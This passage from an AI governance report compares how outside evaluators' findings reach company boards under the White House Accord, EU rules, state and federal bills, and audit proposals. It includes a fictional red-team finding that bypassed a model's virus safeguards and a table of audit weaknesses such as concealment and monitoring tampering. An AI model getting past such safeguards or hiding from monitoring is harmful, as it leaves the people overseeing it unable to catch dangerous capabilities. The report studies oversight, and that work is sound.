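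Requiring an audit doesn't guarantee that directors read the result. The Accord could fill that gap if the companies still honour it in 2028. It calls for the board committee to receive reports from external auditors and evaluators, and doesn't limit this to auditors hired under the Accord. On a natural reading, an Illinois audit would have to go to the committee too.

### The federal proposals

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three major proposals that members had put forward by early December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would create a regulator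 in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

A government evaluator's findings are much more likely to reach the board if the evaluator can block a model's release. Executives can disagree with an adviser without telling the board, but if the government blocked a model, they would soon have to explain to directors why an expected product was missing. The directors might still get a slanted account of the reasons, but they would know to ask about them.

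OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether the government should be able to block the deployment of a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, in which the evaluator could not block deployment. Eight days after OpenAI published it, Anthropic proposed a regime modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed its tests. Under OpenAI's proposal, a serious finding could still reach only the executives unless a separate rule required it to go to the board.

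The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If that liability didn't depend on what the company knew, directors would gain less by staying ignorant of an evaluator's warning. The company would have to pay for the damage either way, so directors would have a reason to try to prevent it.

### Where each measure sends an outside finding

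"Not established" in this table marks an open question, not the absence of a duty.

| Measure | Outside review required? | Recipient | Board's duty to respond | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Yes, but voluntary | Independent board committee | Make sure the company fixes problems; no deadline | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, with two exceptions | AI Office; the board gets external assurance only "as appropriate" | Oversee risk; no duty to answer a finding | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
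| California SB 53 | No | The public, in the company's summary; directors only if an employee reports it | None | Up to $1 million per violation, but not for failing to inform directors |
| New York RAISE Act | No yearly audit | The public and the state, through frameworks and incident reports | None | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
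| Federal proposals | Yes, by the government | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Not established | The government could block the model |

The Accord contains the clearest promise about directors, but there is no penalty for breaking it. Companies face the largest fines in the EU, where they can still decide how much of an external evaluator's work the board sees.

A company could make a promise legally binding by putting it in the framework it publishes under SB 53, because California can penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework. Suppose OpenAI wrote that its Safety and Security Committee would receive every outside evaluator's full report before a launch. If management then withheld one, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. That amount is trivial for OpenAI, but withholding the report would also break the law, which makes it riskier for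 directors to ignore. OpenAI could withdraw the promise later, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

The same rule gives cautious lawyers a reason to have their company promise as little as possible. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, makes outside input optional, so management can keep an evaluator's report from the board without violating the framework.

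## Whether evaluators should report directly to boards

The White House Accord calls for a committee of directors to receive outside evaluators' reports, but it leaves open who delivers them and what the directors must do next. Shortly before the companies signed the accord, more than 100 AI experts published a letter calling for more independent oversight of the leading AI companies (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*).

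Since 2022, researchers have proposed several ways to give AI companies' directors information that doesn't depend on executives. They disagree about whether an employee or an outsider should supply it.

### Internal audit as the board's own source

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, applied the three lines model to AI developers. Internal audit, the third line, would report to the board's audit committee. Schuett argues that part-time directors need an "independent ally" in the company because they rely heavily on executives for information. Internal audit could also commission outsiders to test a model and pass their findings to the board.

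*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that the head of internal audit would tell directors how far to trust the chief risk officer's assessment of how large the risks are. If the auditors thought a company's tests for dangerous capabilities were flawed, they could tell the board, which could investigate and have the tests repeated. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks internal audit could have delayed the release by further weeks or months.

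Schuett also sees problems. Executives can influence internal auditors informally, and few people know both AI and auditing. He found no high-quality studies of whether the three lines model reduces risk, only some on internal audit. In one, a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinationals in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, though their perceptions may not reflect an actual fall in risk.

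Gomez and colleagues describe how an AI company could set up such a team. The team would report each finding to both management and the board, along with a risk rating, a recommendation, management's response and the name of the person responsible for fixing the problem. It would later check that the problem had been fixed. Gomez and colleagues think a company gets the most flexibility from an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. METR or Apollo Research could then work for the head of audit, who could keep the most sensitive material to herself and would report their conclusions to directors.

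This process is slow. An illustrative plan in the paper sets aside 100 days for auditing the company's tests of hacking ability, and even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. If an evaluator found a serious problem a week before a release, internal audit would have to forward the evaluator's report without checking it first.

### Outside reviews of whether a company follows its own rules

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an outside reviewer check whether a company follows its published safety framework, without judging the quality of the framework itself. If a company promised in its framework that the board would see test results before each release, the reviewer could check whether the board saw them. Anthropic has committed to commissioning such reviews.

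The company would appoint the reviewer. The paper suggests starting with one of the four largest accounting firms, ideally with an evaluation firm as a subcontractor, to combine the accountants' skill in checking compliance with the evaluators' knowledge of AI. The board and management would generally get a detailed report, but either the reviewer or the company could deliver it, so the proposal doesn't guarantee that the reviewer reports directly to the board.

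The company would also decide what happens if it fails the review. It could choose to delay nothing, to delay certain actions until it complied in key areas, or to delay them until it complied in all areas. Under the second option, Homewood and colleagues would let the company count only the findings it agrees with. Management could then accept that some paperwork was missing but reject the finding that would delay a launch. Having a board committee rule on disputed findings would prevent this.

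### Audits of the whole company

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want outsiders to examine frontier AI companies as a whole, including the models they use only internally, their security and how they make safety decisions. Some of the authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if companies took this advice.

The paper is clearer than the others about who should read the audit report. Under its proposal, the board and relevant executives should get the full report, as should regulators in some cases. Other employees could get a lightly redacted version, and the public a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. The company could correct factual errors and respond to draft conclusions, and the auditor would keep a record of the objections. The auditor would also recommend fixes, but the paper's section on communicating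 results sets no deadline for directors to reply.

Brundage and colleagues accept that companies now choose and pay their auditors, but warn that this has caused recurring problems in other industries. They want progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors. They also want a body like the PCAOB, which regulates financial auditors, to set standards and withdraw the accreditation of auditors who do poor work.

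The paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence a reader can place in the conclusion:

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, plus a little non-public information | Capabilities that are hard to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
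| 2, moderate | Months | One or more systems in more depth, internal records, staff from several teams | Problems in areas it didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, and any process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that the designers hadn't thought of | Several million dollars a year |

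The authors recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought level 1 was already achievable and level 2 would be achievable by mid-2026. They guessed that levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

A director needs to know an audit's level to interpret its conclusion. A level 1 auditor who reports no evidence of dangerous hacking ability has mostly relied on the company's account of what the auditor was testing. The level also depends on more than the audit's length. Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI would be long enough for level 2, but if OpenAI limited the work to part of one model's training, as Apollo's head of research alleged, a director could learn little from the result about the company as a whole.

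At level 2 the auditor also reads release checklists, escalation logs and decision records. It could therefore discover that nobody had told the board about an earlier evaluator's advice against a release, which testing the model alone would not reveal.

### Employee or outsider

Schuett considered the objection that outside auditors, rather than internal audit, could inform the board. He replied that outsiders may lack context, that companies may not share sensitive information with them, and that an outside audit usually captures only one moment. He concluded that companies need both. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit on its own too close to the company to give credible assurance.

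Schuett wrote before evaluators began working inside AI companies for months at a time, which makes their work less of a snapshot. His point about sensitive information has held up better, judging by the complaints about access at OpenAI. An internal auditor with full access could tell directors what the company had kept from the evaluator, and the evaluator could report a problem that an employee might be afraid to raise.

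### One finding, four ways to deliver it

The following comparison doesn't come from these papers. The fictional evaluator who got past a model's virus safeguards in 9 of 40 attempts reports this to the company on a Monday, rates the problem severe and advises against release until the company has fixed it. The launch is a week away, and the head of safety thinks the test was unrealistic.

If management summarises the finding, directors might get a paragraph on Wednesday saying that testers found a weakness and staff are addressing it. This takes a minute to read and spares directors a false alarm if the test turns out to have a bug. But the executives who want to launch also choose the words, and directors wouldn't learn from the paragraph that the evaluator wanted a delay. An easy improvement would be to apply Brundage and colleagues' rule for public summaries to board papers, so that the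 evaluator confirms the summary is fair. If it refused, directors would at least know there was a dispute.

Suppose instead that the evaluator sends the board committee an unedited copy on the same Monday. Management can't leave out the advice, lower the severity rating or hold the report until after the launch. In the earlier illustrative model of hand-offs, the chance that a warning arrived rose from about 41% to 94% with a separate copy. Each director spends perhaps an hour reading, and management has to write a reply by midweek. The report may contain factual errors because staff haven't had time to check it. The chief executive can still phone the directors and tell them the evaluator is inexperienced.

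A meeting without executives would let directors test that claim. On Thursday they could ask the evaluator what it would have tried with another week, who did the testing, and whether anyone had pressed it to soften the report. An evaluator may say things in private that it wouldn't write down, especially if the company's lawyers will read the document. The committee would have to meet at short notice, and executives might resent being left out. Directors would also hear only the evaluator's side, so they should hear management's reply the same day. An evaluator that wants more work from the company may still hold back if it expects the directors to repeat what it says.

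These three designs fail if the directors read the warning and ignore it. A contract or law could require them to answer in writing by a set deadline, and require the evaluator to tell a regulator if they didn't. The rule would have to distinguish ignoring the advice from considering it and rejecting it for stated reasons. If the evaluator had to report every such rejection, directors might postpone launches just to avoid being reported.

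Escalation to a regulator is also the hardest option to make work. The evaluator would need protection from a lawsuit for breaking confidentiality, and the company might give it less access from the start. Most importantly, the regulator must be able to act before the launch. CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain have an advisory role and can't block a launch.

For severe findings, the best default is probably to send the board an unedited copy of the evaluator's report, because this costs little and a company could adopt it without a new law. The evaluator and the directors should also each be able to ask for a private meeting. Requiring evaluators to report to a regulator makes more sense once a regulator has the power to stop a release.

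### What a direct line would improve

Schuett's main argument also supports direct reporting by outsiders. Directors are legally responsible for overseeing risk, but Schuett says executives may tell the board only what they think it wants to hear. Sending findings straight to directors bypasses those executives.

Reporting directly to the board doesn't make an evaluator independent of the company, however. Homewood and colleagues point out that reviewers want to keep large clients, and that small reviewers may depend on them even more. Brundage and colleagues note that in other fields, a client usually becomes a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. Frontier AI may have too few companies for that rule. If an evaluator worked only for the six that signed the Accord and each paid the same, it would get nearly 17% of its income from each. Direct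 reporting would therefore work better if the board committee also chose the evaluator and set its fee.

A further argument for direct reporting follows from the cases of banks, auditors and company directors. A direct report creates a dated record of what directors knew, which gives directors who are sent the report a good reason to ask questions before the launch. Homewood and colleagues describe a drawback. A review showing that a company knew of a potential harm and didn't respond properly could help to prove negligence, and they list this among the reasons employees may hold back from reviewers. But directors who respond well can use the same record in their defence.

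Reporting directly to the board also makes a finding harder to suppress. When an evaluator deals only with a staff contact, the finding can stop there if that person keeps quiet or loses their job. Once four directors have a copy, management has to persuade all of them to ignore it. Executives who know this in advance may fix the problem themselves. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, so most of the benefit of a direct line might come before any director hears of a problem.

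### Whether directors could use the reports

Most directors can't judge whether a biology test was realistic, and a frightening report could lead them to delay a safe model. A technical adviser who works for the committee rather than management could work out what the evaluator and management disagree about and whether more testing would settle it, without repeating the evaluation. In the virus example, the company could ask ten people with no training in biology to attempt the same attack. If several succeeded, management could no longer say that only experts could do it.

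Recruiting an adviser would be difficult because many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. Brundage and colleagues raise the same problem about auditors and recommend that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company they audit. That rule would also suit an adviser. A standard format for reports would help too, and the one Brundage and colleagues propose would include the scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations.

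Directors could also get too many reports. Schuett warns of "assurance fatigue", which sets in when a board hears from many uncoordinated sources. The Federal Reserve proposed sending fewer findings to bank boards for a similar reason. Suppose an AI company releases a major model every 110 days, a pace that Gomez and colleagues cite, and four evaluators each produce ten findings per model. If every finding went directly to the board, directors would receive about 130 a year. If only one in 20 were severe enough to go to them directly, they would receive about seven.

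Direct reporting needs a severity threshold. A finding might qualify if it concerns the executives' own conduct, if the evaluator advises against release, or if the company refused access the evaluator considered essential. Serious problems left unfixed past a deadline should also qualify. The evaluator has to rate severity, because otherwise management could keep a finding just below the threshold. Some evaluators would exaggerate to get attention, but the committee's adviser could compare their past ratings with what happened later.

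To reduce fatigue, Schuett suggests that internal audit and outside evaluators submit integrated reports where appropriate. Directors could then read one document instead of five. But someone has to decide what to leave out, and if that person is an internal auditor under pressure from executives, the evaluator's warning could again fail to reach the board. Attaching the original reports would reduce this risk. It would also make the file longer, though directors wouldn't need to read all of it.

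Neither an adviser nor a threshold helps much if the chief executive controls the board, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. A director there might still ask questions to protect herself from a lawsuit, but that is a weak safeguard. This is less of a problem at OpenAI, where the Safety and Security Committee has already delayed models. Homewood and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could receive a report like the board's, and the evaluator could send its report there too. At a company with a controlling shareholder, the right to publish findings or take them to a regulator would probably be more useful to an evaluator than reporting directly to the board.

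### Whether engineers would share less

Engineers may be less open with an evaluator that bypasses their managers and reports directly to the board. Homewood and colleagues list several reasons why employees withhold information from reviewers, including fear of retaliation, worry about confidentiality agreements and the belief that speaking up won't change anything. Money can also be a reason. Homewood and colleagues cite an experiment in which people behaved dishonestly as a group when they shared the reward, and suggest that a model launch or a rising company valuation could act as such a reward.

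They also cite evidence that employees may tell reviewers about problems they haven't shared with upper management. Both effects could easily occur in the same company. An engineer might be relieved to tell an outsider that nobody has checked the monitoring logs for a month, then regret it when the remark appears in a board paper.

Evaluators can limit the damage by interviewing staff in private and leaving their names out of reports. The severity threshold also helps, since ordinary bugs would stay with the engineers who can fix them. For severe findings, the team could have two days to correct factual errors, with the committee's chair already aware that a report is coming. Homewood and colleagues also want management to explain exactly what confidentiality agreements allow employees to say. OpenAI's staff would be wise to get that explanation in writing, given that the company has dismissed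 three safety researchers.

Routing findings through internal audit might reassure engineers further, because the auditors are colleagues who know the systems and can protect trade secrets. But executives may be able to influence them, so the evaluator should be free to send a severe finding directly to the committee if internal audit doesn't forward it within, say, a day.

### Whether publication or a regulator would work better

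Homewood and colleagues think publishing a detailed report gives a company strong reasons to follow its rules. Publication lets customers, journalists and competitors press for changes that a friendly board might never demand. But companies resist publishing bad news, and their approval procedures can be slow. A board can also read findings that evaluators often can't publish, such as those that would help attackers or concern internal-only models.

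A regulator with the power to stop a release would be a stronger check than a board, especially a board that the chief executive controls. Such a regulator would also change how companies treat evaluators. Homewood and colleagues warn that a company may start to censor itself if it gives detailed results to bodies close to a regulator. Bank examiners address this problem partly through a legal right to see the records, which AI evaluators lack.

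Brundage and colleagues propose that a company's board, its regulators and the public each get a version of the same audit. The order in which they get it matters when a launch is close, because directors can postpone a release the day they hear of a problem, without waiting for a public outcry or a new law. If directors knew about a severe finding and launched anyway without giving a reason, telling them again would be pointless, and the evaluator would need permission to tell someone else.
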